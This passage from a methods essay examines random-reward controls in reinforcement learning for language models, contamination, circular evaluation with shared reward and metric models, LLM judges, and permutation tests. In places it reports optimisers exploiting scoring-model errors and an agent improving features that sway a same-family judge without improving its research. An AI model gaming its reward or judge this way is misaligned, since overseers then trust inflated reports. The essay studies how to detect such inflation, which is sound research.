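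The training runs of Chen and colleagues are better evidence against the conjecture, because under random rewards accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping did make the model's choices more predictable, as Shao and colleagues had expected, so it can bias a model towards its habits. But accuracy also rose in unclipped runs where the model's choices became less predictable. A distilled Llama model (one trained to imitate a stronger model) improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 unclipped steps, before its gradients exploded at around step 150.

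### Memorised test problems

If a model saw the test problems and their solutions during its original training, random rewards might only make it better at recalling them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they reproduced the rest word for word. The table shows the percentage of exact completions. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions, and LiveMathBench is a set of problems newer than the models.

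| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen's score is hard to explain unless it had seen the problems before. Shao and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, every reward except the true one changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so small differences may be noise.

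Wu and colleagues then trained the model on problems it could not have memorised. They used a program to generate random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps, trained the model on 700 of them and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable, with at most small gains on the five-step problems and even smaller gains on the ten-step ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500.

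However, the comparison changes more than the chance of memorisation. A model can approach a long arithmetic expression in fewer ways than a competition question, so changing its usual approach may help less. The true reward also gave partial credit for close answers, while the random reward was still all or nothing.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen's perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell while its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. Both rose in Llama and OLMo. They also copied internal activity from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer. In Qwen, copying from layers up to the twentieth recovered much of the improved accuracy, but copying from the next layer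 recovered far less. Llama showed no such pattern.

These measurements fit recall, but Yan and colleagues count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also be true of a question the model had learned to solve. They chose MinervaMath as a second contaminated test set because its scores changed so much under uninformative rewards. However, Qwen could reproduce almost none of it in Wu and colleagues' completion test. Unless the model had seen the solutions in another form, its gain on MinervaMath is evidence that memorisation is not the whole explanation.

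Shao and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-Math-7B also keeps its accuracy when the numbers in familiar questions change, even though a memorised answer would then be wrong. The model could still have memorised how to solve those questions. Contamination therefore probably inflates the MATH-500 result, but a model can improve under random rewards without having memorised the test, since OLMo models do so on newly generated problems.

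### A baseline that is too low

Part of the 21.4 points may come from a poor starting score. Shao and colleagues tried several prompts on the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Text around the problem | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Qwen's default instructions | 49.4 |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8 |
| A longer set of instructions from another study | 61.6 |
| A request to begin by using Python | 64.4 |
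| A paragraph of meaningless Latin filler | 68.8 |

The filler text raised the model's score by 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as 300 steps of training on random rewards did. Not every irrelevant text helps, and Shao and colleagues do not explain why this one does. But the model could clearly do much better than its initial score suggested.

Wu and colleagues report that the untrained model had not learned to use the chat template, the standard text that marks turns in a conversation, and scored much lower with it. They conclude that much of the gain from training was adaptation to the template, since the trained model mostly caught up with the score the untrained one achieved without it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat prompting with worked examples, which requires no training, before anyone credits it with improving reasoning.

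The choice of prompt changes the presence effect more than the structure effect, because the structure effect compares two trained runs and the untrained score cancels out. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without improving the models' capability.

### Algorithms that follow the true gradient

Oertell and colleagues place the cause in the training algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5 mathematics models with four methods. RLOO (reinforce leave-one-out) gives each answer the advantage

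$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j,$$

its reward minus the average of the other answers' rewards. It doesn't use clipping, and its average update follows the true gradient of expected reward. REBEL, the second method, approximates a related gradient by fitting differences in reward between pairs of answers. The other two were GRPO and PPO, an older method that also uses clipping.

Under random rewards, performance stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, and under true rewards it rose. With PPO and GRPO, random rewards changed performance considerably in either direction. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. (A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices.)

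To rule out effects specific to language models, Oertell and colleagues also used a simple choice between two options with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while a plain policy gradient did not. Clipping can explain this drift because it prevents high probabilities from being pushed down. Dividing by the standard deviation cannot explain it, because random advantages still average zero after the division.

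The experiments with language models are harder to interpret. Individual runs can drift even with an unbiased method, so if accuracy stays flat, the updates must be too small or too scattered to change it much. RLOO's stability might come partly from its smaller advantages, which are about half the size of GRPO's under coin-flip rewards because RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation. Chen and colleagues also saw large gains after removing clipping from GRPO, so avoiding the bias from clipping does not guarantee that accuracy will stay flat under random rewards.

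### The starting model and the prompt

Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models gain more from random rewards because fewer of their answers are wrong, leaving fewer mistakes for chance to reinforce. Suppose n_c of a group's n answers are correct. Correct rewards, after subtraction of the group mean, would give those answers a total of n_c(1 − n_c/n). Chen and colleagues call the shortfall from this total the damage, and show that under coin flips its average and variance are

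$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}] = \frac{n_c(n-n_c)}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{damage}) = \frac{n_c(n-n_c)}{4n}.$$

With 16 answers, the average damage is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if fourteen are. This helps explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, but not why it rises, because the average damage always equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have given. The average damage is also 1.75 if only two answers are correct, so by this measure random rewards harm a very weak model no more than a strong one. Chen and colleagues add that in strong models, less of the damage comes from rewarding wrong answers, but random rewards still favour neither right nor wrong answers on average.

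Their experiments show that the starting model matters. The distilled Llama improved, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. On a harder training set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without improving much, while the stronger QwQ-32B improved steadily at first. Chen and colleagues take the Llama result as evidence against contamination, although they describe the distilled Llama's base model and teacher as contaminated on MATH-500.

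Mao and colleagues separated the effect of the model from that of its answers' quality. They used two published checkpoints of OLMo-2, a seven-billion-parameter model. The earlier came from the end of general pre-training, and the later had trained on another five billion tokens of selected, more task-focused text. They had each checkpoint produce a fixed set of answers, then trained both checkpoints on both sets, using identical random rewards. They tested the trained models on newly generated arithmetic word problems. Each row summarises 16 runs of 500 updates.

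| Answers written by | Model trained | Accuracy before (%) | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later version gained more from each set, although both models saw the same answers with the same rewards. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance therefore can't explain the difference.

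The comparison in which the later version trained on its own answers is much better evidence that it responds more strongly in general. When it trained on the earlier version's answers, the mean gain over sixteen runs was 4.5 points, but the best run gained 66.5, so the other fifteen gained only about 0.4 points on average. When it trained on its own answers, the mean gain without the best run would still be about 11.7 points.

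Mao and colleagues also tested whether the prompt provides the guidance that a random reward does not. They replaced every question with random tokens. In one condition, they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In the other, the whole prompt was random. The model, a somewhat later version of OLMo-2, started at 20.5% accuracy in both conditions.

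The best of 32 runs with the instruction reached 68.5% accuracy, while accuracy without it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. So a model can improve at arithmetic without seeing a real problem or receiving an informative reward, provided the prompt brings out the right kind of behaviour. The model can't have improved by recalling particular answers, because there were no questions to match them to.

Mao and colleagues interpret these results as a measure of "reachability", meaning how far a model can improve under a given kind of training. They also allow that the mechanism may be shallow, such as the model learning to more reliably produce answers it could already find. For a control experiment, this distinction matters less than the fact that the instructions alone can carry information about the task, even when the reward carries none.

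### Why a few runs gain so much

The mean gain under random rewards can describe a typical run poorly because results can vary widely between runs. In ordinary GRPO training, where the model writes new answers as it learns, the OLMo-2 version that started at 13.5% accuracy gained 26.8 points on average over eight runs. Four of them finished between 59.0% and 77.5%. Given that mean, the other four must have ended, on average, between six points below their starting accuracy and four points above it.

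Chance can produce such a split even if it favours no direction. Suppose a habit such as writing code spreads or fades like a trait under genetic drift, and its share of answers, averaged across runs, stays at 65%. Eventually the habit takes over in 65% of runs and disappears in the rest. At Qwen2.5-Math-7B's original accuracies, runs where it took over would score about 61% and the others 28%, so the average would stay at 49%. Once nearly every answer in a run contains code, random rewards can no longer change the habit much, because there are hardly any answers without code to reinforce. Similarly, Shao and colleagues saw accuracy wander for a while, rise and then stay high.

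A low starting score makes a positive average gain more likely. A model that scores 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain more than 80. Most changes to a well-trained model's weights make it worse, as the theory of drift predicts, but these base models were far from their best performance, so a random change could uncover a much better way of answering.

The gains also vary between neighbouring checkpoints. Over twelve versions of OLMo-2 from the later stage of training, the mean gain under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. An experimenter who tested one checkpoint with one seed might conclude that the control was useless, harmful or nearly as good as the true reward. Some of the graphs by Mao and colleagues report only the best run at each checkpoint, which shows what gain is possible but gives little indication of what gain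 to expect.

The same cause may explain why laboratories report different results. Shao and colleagues report consistent gains with clipping over several seeds, while Chen and colleagues report some declines. The two groups used different software and prompts, and changing the prompt alone can shift this model's starting score by nearly 20 points.

### What to credit to the true reward

An experimenter should credit the true reward only with the structure effect. This effect differs greatly between base models, even for the same kind of reward.

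| Base model and test | Gain, random reward | Gain, true reward | Structure effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 21.4 | 29.1 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 10.2 | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| OLMo-2 early in pre-training, new arithmetic problems | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| OLMo-2 at the end of pre-training, new arithmetic problems | 4.3 | 79.5 | 75.2 |

Researchers therefore have to run the control on several base models, preferably from different families. Shao and colleagues repeated two published training methods, one that uses the model's own majority votes as labels and one that trains on a single problem. Both worked well on Qwen models and often failed on others. Someone who had tested them only on Qwen could have credited the training signal with gains that random rewards also produce there.

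The test items should be newer than the base model, or come from a generator, so that recall cannot raise the scores. They should also resemble the original task. If random rewards help on competition problems but not on long sums, either contamination or the change of task could explain the difference. New competition problems would better separate these explanations. The untrained model should get the best prompt available, or at least the same choice of prompts as the trained models.

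Two runs can reach similar accuracy in different ways, so a small structure effect doesn't mean that the model learned the same thing from both rewards. Under true rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B first wrote more code and later less, as its solutions in ordinary language became more accurate. Under random rewards, it kept writing code. Recording how the model solves problems may therefore reveal an effect of the true reward that doesn't appear in the score.

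It is also important not to confuse a random reward with a noisy one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of faulty answer checkers. If a checker accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, the average signal shrinks by the factor

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^- .$$

A coin flip has J = 0. If a checker gives the opposite verdict 40% of the time, J is 0.2, and the reward still favours correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. When the rewards for 50% of questions were flipped, it learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning. So success with a very inaccurate reward is poor evidence that the reward's content did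 not matter, and tolerance for noise, like the response to random rewards, has to be measured for each base model.

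## When the metric and the objective share a model

The structure effect is the difference between two measured outcomes, so it depends on how they are measured. Many experiments measure them with the same model that supplied the reward, or a closely related one. Takahashi added a shuffled landscape to *Conchordal* because of this circular evaluation, but a shuffle alone does not remove the circularity. If one model supplies both the reward and the metric, the true run scores higher than the shuffled run whenever the optimiser works, even if its products are worthless.

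### How shared errors inflate the structure effect

Let V be the real quality of a candidate. The reward is R = V + e, where e is the scoring model's error, and the metric is M = V + e′. We measure everything relative to the average starting candidate, so V, e and e′ all average zero. Suppose also that they follow a joint normal distribution and that neither error is correlated with V. If the optimiser finds candidates with reward r, then on average

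$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid R=r] = r\,\frac{\mathrm{var}\,V}{\mathrm{var}\,V+\mathrm{var}\,e}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[M \mid R=r] = r\,\frac{\mathrm{var}\,V+\mathrm{cov}(e,e')}{\mathrm{var}\,V+\mathrm{var}\,e} .$$

These are ordinary regression formulas. They differ only in the covariance of the two errors, which is zero if the metric's errors are independent of the reward's.

Suppose that V, e and e′ each have variance 1, that the errors have a correlation of 0.8, and that the optimiser reaches r = 2. The average quality is then 1.0, but the metric reads 1.8. An independent metric would read 1.0. Now suppose that all candidates are equally good, so var V = 0 and the optimiser can select only errors. At r = 2 the shared metric still reads 1.6, while an independent one reads zero. (A reward of 2 is more extreme in this case, because rewards vary less. With equally strong selection the shared metric would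 read 1.13, which is still entirely false.)

In the shuffled run, the reward a candidate receives is unrelated to V, e and e′, so both metrics average zero throughout, apart from any effect of drift. The shared metric therefore gives a structure effect of 1.8 when the real one is 1.0, and 1.6 when the real one is zero. More runs and a significance test would only establish the wrong number more precisely. If the metric is the reward model itself, then e′ = e and the metric is 2 in both cases, so the comparison shows only that the optimiser can increase its own objective.

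A shuffle does remove a simpler kind of bias. Language model judges tend to prefer text from their own model family, and this bias can also enter through training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) defines the second case as a judge inflating a model's score when the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data. If such a judge adds the same bonus to every output, the bonus cancels in the structure effect because the true and shuffled runs both receive it. It cancels only in part if one run drifts further than the other from the style the judge prefers.

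*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) takes a stricter view, arguing that judging a language model with a language model is circular by construction, so neither a better model nor better calibration can remove the problem. The formulas suggest that a better model does help. With an error variance of 0.1 instead of 1, and the same correlation and r, quality is 1.82 and the shared metric is 1.96, a small exaggeration. But nobody can learn the error variance from the circular scores alone, because a rise in V + e looks the same whether V or e rose, so the paper is right that the justification has to come from outside.

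### Two rewards and two metrics

The remedy is to score both runs with both metrics. This takes no extra training, only a second evaluation of outputs that already exist. With the numbers above, the results would be:

| | Shared metric | Independent metric |
|---|---|---|
| **True reward, real quality varies** | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| **True reward, all candidates equally good** | 1.6 | 0 |
| **Shuffled reward, either case** | 0 | 0 |

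The inflation is the structure effect on the shared metric minus the structure effect on the independent metric. It is 0.8 in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

| Structure effect, shared metric | Structure effect, independent metric | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Large | About as large | The content of the reward improved quality, unless the second metric also shares its errors |
| Large | Smaller but positive | Part of the gain is real |
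| Large | Zero | The optimiser exploited the scoring model's errors, or the second metric cannot detect the improvement |
| Large | Negative | The reward led the optimiser to sacrifice quality |
| Zero | Zero | The optimiser failed, or the reward had no usable structure |
| Zero | Positive | The shared metric has reached its ceiling, or the result is noise |

Han, Mubarak and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models*, likewise conclude from systems that generate images, music and video that gains on an optimised score need confirmation outside that scoring path. They also find that training on people's preferences can make outputs more popular without making them fit the text better, so an independent metric should measure the quality the experimenter wants.

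Comparing the sizes of the two effects requires a common scale, and dividing each metric by its standard deviation does not provide one. If true quality has a variance of 1 and the independent metric adds error with a variance of 3, the metric's standard deviation is 2, and a real gain of 1.0 shrinks to half a standard deviation. A very noisy metric could fail to detect the gain. Before interpreting a zero in the independent column, the experimenter should check that the metric can separate outputs of known good and bad quality.

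### A second seed or a second half of the data

Chemists have a version of this design with three scores. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, describe how Renz and colleagues introduced it in 2019. The task was to generate molecules that act on a given protein. Renz and colleagues split a set of known molecules into two halves and trained three classifiers to predict activity:

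1. The optimisation model learned from the first half, and its score was the reward.
2. The model control learned from the same half with a different random seed.
3. The data control learned from the second half.

All three were random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees. A molecule that scores well because of a chance feature of the first forest should score well only on that forest. If its score instead depends on a quirk of the first half of the data, it should also score well on the model control but not on the data control.

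Renz and colleagues ran three optimisers on data for three proteins. The optimisation score rose throughout, while the two control scores levelled off well below it and sometimes fell. They concluded that the optimisers had exploited biases specific to the model and its data, and recommended ending a run when the control scores stop rising.

The formulas above predict such a gap even without exploitation. At r = 2, an independent metric gives only 1.0, because candidates with high rewards tend to have errors that raised their reward and that another model does not repeat. The same gap would appear among unoptimised molecules with high rewards. Langevin and colleagues therefore set aside a tenth of the molecules, added close chemical variants to smooth the estimates, and compared the three scores on them. The classifiers' scores already differed on these molecules. For one protein, even the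 molecules with the highest optimisation scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data-control scores below 0.2.

They then used these molecules to predict the control scores that each run should produce. For every optimisation score in the run, they drew control scores from set-aside molecules with a similar optimisation score. The actual control scores did not fall below the resulting 95% intervals, so disagreement between the classifiers could explain the whole gap. The small datasets help explain this disagreement, since each had only 667 to 842 molecules, of which 40 to 140 were active.

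Langevin and colleagues also built two tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start. For one, they paired similar molecules and put one of each pair in each half. For the other, they used larger forests and required at least three molecules in each final branch. On these tasks the gap nearly vanished. However, they also started the optimisers from the set-aside molecules instead of a random sample of a large database, so better classifiers may not be the only reason the gap shrank.

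This reply is convincing about the original gap, but, as Langevin and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that optimisers leave errors unexploited. The prediction is also reliable only for rewards that occur among ordinary molecules, and optimisers are meant to go beyond them. Most importantly, all three classifiers gave high scores to some molecules from the improved tasks that were chemically implausible, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings or long chains containing sulphur. The three models used the same kind of forest and described molecules in the same way, so they could share errors that neither a new seed nor new data would reveal.

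Neither study included a shuffled run, but even with one, the control scores would still be needed to detect inflation. Stopping a run when those scores peak uses them to choose a checkpoint, so the final comparison needs another metric.

### Another version or another encoder

For image generators, the shared model is usually CLIP, which supplies the reward in ASAL and is a component of many generators. *SelfEval* (Rambhatla and Misra, 2023) compared two generators that used different versions of CLIP to encode their text prompts. The ranking of the two generators flipped depending on which of these versions was used to measure how well the images fitted the prompts.

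No one had trained these generators to raise a CLIP score, so the result concerns a shared component, not a shared reward. It still shows that the choice of CLIP version can decide which generator ranks higher. A flipped ranking does not show which version is right, and versions that agree may share the same error. Rambhatla and Misra point out that CLIP is poor at counting, spatial relations and matching attributes to objects, which matter in about a quarter of the prompts in DrawBench, a common test set. Their method avoids a separate scoring model by testing whether the generator assigns a real photograph the highest probability under its correct caption. The correct answers therefore do not depend on any model, but the test measures how well a generator recognises pictures rather than the pictures it makes. The method's rankings agreed with those of human raters.

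A different check is to change the reward and keep the metrics. In *ReDiF*, Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) trained fast image generators to imitate slow ones. The reward was the similarity, measured with CLIP or other image encoders, between the pictures the two generators made from the same starting noise. Two "non-semantic" controls instead used pixel differences or a statistical divergence. The table includes FID, which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones (lower is better). The first two columns of results are for small ImageNet pictures, and the last is for larger, captioned COCO pictures.

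| Reward | CLIP similarity to slow generator | FID, ImageNet | FID, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.04 | 31.45 |
| CLIP | 0.8836 | 18.84 | 27.42 |
| Four encoders, including CLIP | 0.8793 | 18.60 | 26.36 |
| Pixel difference | 0.8801 | 20.55 | 29.80 |
| Divergence | 0.8863 | 23.01 | 30.13 |

Tighkhorshid and colleagues rightly mark the CLIP column as not independent for rewards that contain CLIP, but those rewards do not score visibly higher in it. The divergence reward has the highest CLIP similarity even though it does not use CLIP, and the differences between rewards are about as large as the variation between runs. The divergence reward also has the worst FID of the trained versions. A shared model can inflate a score, and checking whether it did requires a second metric.

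The pixel reward improved FID by 89% as much as the CLIP reward did on ImageNet, and by 41% as much on COCO. The pixel reward is also informative, since it favours pictures that match the slow generator's, so the ImageNet result does not show that most of the gain was a presence effect. Shuffling the CLIP rewards among the pictures in each batch would show how much of the improvement depends on pairing rewards with the correct pictures.

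The reward also kept rising after the pictures had stopped improving. When Tighkhorshid and colleagues extended a COCO run from 20 to 50 epochs, the pictures showed structured artefacts by epoch 35, which the reward did not penalise. They therefore used FID on separate pictures to decide how long to train. In a two-by-two comparison, the same excess training would appear as a growing gap between the columns in the true row, so it helps to score both runs at several points during training.

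### Judges from another family

In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a search system ranks documents using the same language model that judges its results. They took 60 systems from a 2024 competition and re-sorted each system's documents by grades from Umbrela, a language-model judge that grades how relevant a document is to a query. They then scored the new rankings using NDCG, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, once with Umbrela's grades and once with human labels.

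Re-sorting improved the rankings according to the human labels, so Umbrela's grades contained information about relevance. But Umbrela's own scores exaggerated the result, with twelve systems scoring above 0.95 by its grades and only 0.68 to 0.72 by the human labels. Because the reward and the metric shared every error, sorting by the grades almost guaranteed a near-perfect score for any system that had found the documents Umbrela graded highly.

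Comparison with human labels revealed the inflation. Shuffling the grades would not have revealed it, because shuffling would have scrambled rankings that were already fairly good, and the unshuffled version would have scored much higher on both metrics.

Dietz and colleagues also report that in 8% of pairs of the original systems, Umbrela and the human labels disagreed about which system was better. After re-sorting, this rose to 18%, and Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top 20 systems alone it was 0.44. These figures are weaker evidence of circularity than the inflated scores, because sorting every system by the same grades makes the systems more alike and their order harder to determine. And as *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) notes, weak systems that any judge can recognise raise such correlations, so tau tends to fall when only the best systems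 are compared.

*DoGMaTiQ* also warns that circularity can arise by accident when two stages of an experiment use the same language model or a similar prompt. To guard against this, it uses models from two different families. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that writes and revises papers for a judge from its own model family can improve the features that affect the judge's score without improving the research. Statistical calibration measures how uncertain such a judge's scores are, but it adds no information that the judge lacked.

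Using a judge from another model family reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had models mark each other's answers to questions with known solutions. Judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. This effect was largest for models from the same company or family, but it was not limited to them. Judges also underestimated models that were more accurate than they were. A weak independent judge can therefore hide a real structure effect or inflate a false one.

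Even using a different kind of model as the metric may not make it independent of the objective. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with two "decision models" from different companies, built specifically to apply grading criteria. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and they tended to make the same errors. The paper lists possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement between the human raters, but reports that its data cannot separate them.

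When human raters disagree, their labels are noisy, and noisy labels can make independent judges look correlated. Suppose two judges have errors e₁ and e₂, and the human label has an error h. Measuring each judge's error by subtracting the label gives e₁ − h and e₂ − h, which both contain h. If the three errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between the two differences is 0.5. Some of the similarity between judges in studies that measure error this way may therefore come from the labels.

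### Measurements and people

A measurement that involves no learned model avoids this circularity more thoroughly. In *ZapGPT*, the instruction was "form a cluster", and the researchers measured the average distance between the simulated cells. For each size of the grid of arrows, they took the runs with the best and worst vision-language scores out of 30 and simulated each result 30 times. The cells moved significantly closer together in the best runs (p < 0.001) but moved little or inconsistently in the worst, where the change for the 5 by 5 grid was not significant (p > 0.3).

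This is good evidence that the ratings were related to real clustering, but the shuffled row of the two-by-two design is still empty. The worst runs cannot replace shuffled ones, because the researchers picked them for their low ratings. A fixed grid of arrows gathers cells wherever the arrows point towards each other, so some grids that evolved under shuffled ratings would also produce clusters. Only shuffled runs could show how often this happens. Correlating rating and distance across all 30 runs would also be more informative than comparing the two extremes.

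Simple measurements cover only part of what people want. The distance between cells captures nearly all of what "form a cluster" means, but no such number exists for "a caterpillar". *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) recommends combining simple measurements with a model judge's ratings in studies of AI search engines. Researchers should keep at least one metric that needs no judge, such as clicks or citations, and check the judge against human ratings. The judge should come from a different model family than the generator and should not know which condition a text belongs to. In a shuffled-reward experiment, hiding the condition means mixing the outputs of the two runs in random order and removing anything that identifies which run they came from.

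Human raters are often the best independent metric. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of reporting guidelines for language-model judges, cites a study that trained a model on a language model's feedback and then asked people how harmless the result was and how often they preferred it. But people are independent only if they judge for themselves. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which assessors who saw a language model's answer first were more likely to agree with it, even when it was clearly wrong. They suggest planting errors to test whether assessors are paying attention. Human raters can also share the reward model's errors if it learned from human ratings. For example, if the original raters preferred long answers, new raters may well favour the same padding.

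A modest number of human ratings can also show how independent an automatic metric is. Let H = V + h be the rating of an output, with h unrelated to the error in the reward. On a random sample of outputs from before training,

$$\mathrm{cov}(R, M) - \mathrm{cov}(R, H) = \mathrm{cov}(e, e') .$$

In the earlier example this is 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8. Noise in the ratings biases the comparison of judges above, but it only makes this calculation less precise. If h also has variance 1, 500 rated outputs give a standard error of about 0.1. The ratings must be on the same scale as the reward and the metric, and the estimate applies to ordinary outputs. An optimiser may find stranger outputs where the two models share much larger errors, so people should also rate a sample of the final outputs from both the true and the shuffled run.

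## Reading the comparison: runs, seeds and effect sizes

A finished run counts as one independent observation, whatever the metric and however many of its outputs are scored. All the candidates in an evolutionary run descend from the same early survivors, and all the answers of a trained model come from the same weights. If a model happens to pick up a useful behaviour early in training, every later answer benefits. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) raises the same problem for training documents, because learning from one document changes the parameters that process all the others.

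Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, uses the term pseudoreplication for counting such outputs as if they were independent. A million simulated network packets are still a single observation if they all come from one run. For one measurement in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), counting every row of data separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold and made the standard error more than ten times too small.

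A bigger test set doesn't reduce the variation between runs. Suppose a model's true accuracy varies between runs with variance σ², and testing each run on a fresh sample of questions adds variance v. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, show for a similar measure that the average of n runs then has variance (σ² + v)/n. More questions reduce only v. If true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs and each run answers 500 questions, the measured accuracy of one run has a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. With 50,000 questions it would still be 5.0.

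How much runs vary also depends on which outcome is measured. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the accuracy of a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model varied by 7.7 points across three seeds, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the study. Yet the model reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, in all three runs. One run might be enough to show an effect on the language of the reasoning, but not on accuracy.

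### Permuting the arms

Permutation creates the control arm, and it can also test whether the two arms differ. The experimenter permutes the labels "true" and "shuffled" among the finished runs, which needs no new training. If both arms produce the same distribution of outcomes, each outcome was equally likely to occur under either label.

With three true runs and three shuffled ones, there are 20 ways to choose which three outcomes to label "true". If the true runs have the three best outcomes, only one of the 20 labellings gives such a large difference in their favour, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, the smallest possible with three runs per group. A two-sided test also counts the labelling that gives the true runs the three worst outcomes, so its smallest possible p-value is 2/20 = 0.10.

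If each true run has a matched shuffled run with the same starting weights and data order, the experimenter swaps labels only within pairs. This leaves 2ⁿ labellings for n pairs.

| Runs per arm | Labellings, unmatched | Smallest two-sided p | Labellings, matched | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 32 | 0.0625 |
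| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 64 | 0.031 |

*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of training a small language model, with three runs of each. On one measure of accuracy, the worst run of the new method beat the best run of the old one by 4.4 percentage points. An exact two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.10, the lowest value possible with three runs per arm. This reflects a limit of the test rather than weak evidence, because the test doesn't account for how closely the runs in each arm agree. A t-test does, but with so few runs it relies heavily on the assumption that outcomes are normally distributed.

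Matching can still be worthwhile with six or more pairs, because it removes variation that the two runs in a pair share. However, if the shuffle draws from the same random-number generator as the rest of the program, its extra draws change every later random choice, and the runs no longer match. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends a separate generator for each component of an experiment, which avoids this.

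With 15 runs per arm there are about 155 million labellings, so the experimenter would draw a random sample of them instead. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show how to calculate the p-value. If b of m sampled labellings give a difference at least as large as the observed one, then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1} .$$

The extra 1 stands for the observed labelling. Without it, the formula would be b/m, which can be zero, a value no exact test could give, and which rejects too often. With 20 sampled labellings and a threshold of 0.05, b/m produces false positives 2/21 of the time, or 9.5%. According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the formula with the extra 1 is exact if the sampled labellings are all distinct and exclude the observed one. If the same labelling can come up twice, the formula gives a slightly larger p-value than necessary,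 which is safer than giving one that is too small. Sampling more labellings does not remove the limits in the table, because with three runs against three, about a tenth of the draws will reproduce the observed split or its mirror image.

The label test is exact for the hypothesis that the two arms have the same distribution, as *Randomization Inference* (2024) explains, but not for the hypothesis that they have the same mean. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) warns that a rejection may come from unequal variances combined with unequal group sizes. This can easily happen here, because researchers tend to run fewer controls, and shuffled runs may drift further apart than true ones. Suppose there are 12 true runs with a standard deviation of 1 and three shuffled runs with a standard deviation of 5. The real standard error of the difference in means is 2.9, while relabelling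 implies about 1.6. Using the same number of runs in each arm largely removes the problem.

### Several shuffles and several seeds

A frozen shuffle adds random variation that averaging over seeds does not remove. Knopov and Shvai describe the same problem for test sets. If two methods share one test set that happens to suit one of them, more runs don't reduce the advantage, and the variation between runs doesn't reveal it. By analogy, training with ten seeds on a single frozen shuffle gives a precise estimate of that shuffle's effect, but not of the effect of shuffling in general.

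Let Y_jk be the outcome of seed k under shuffle j:

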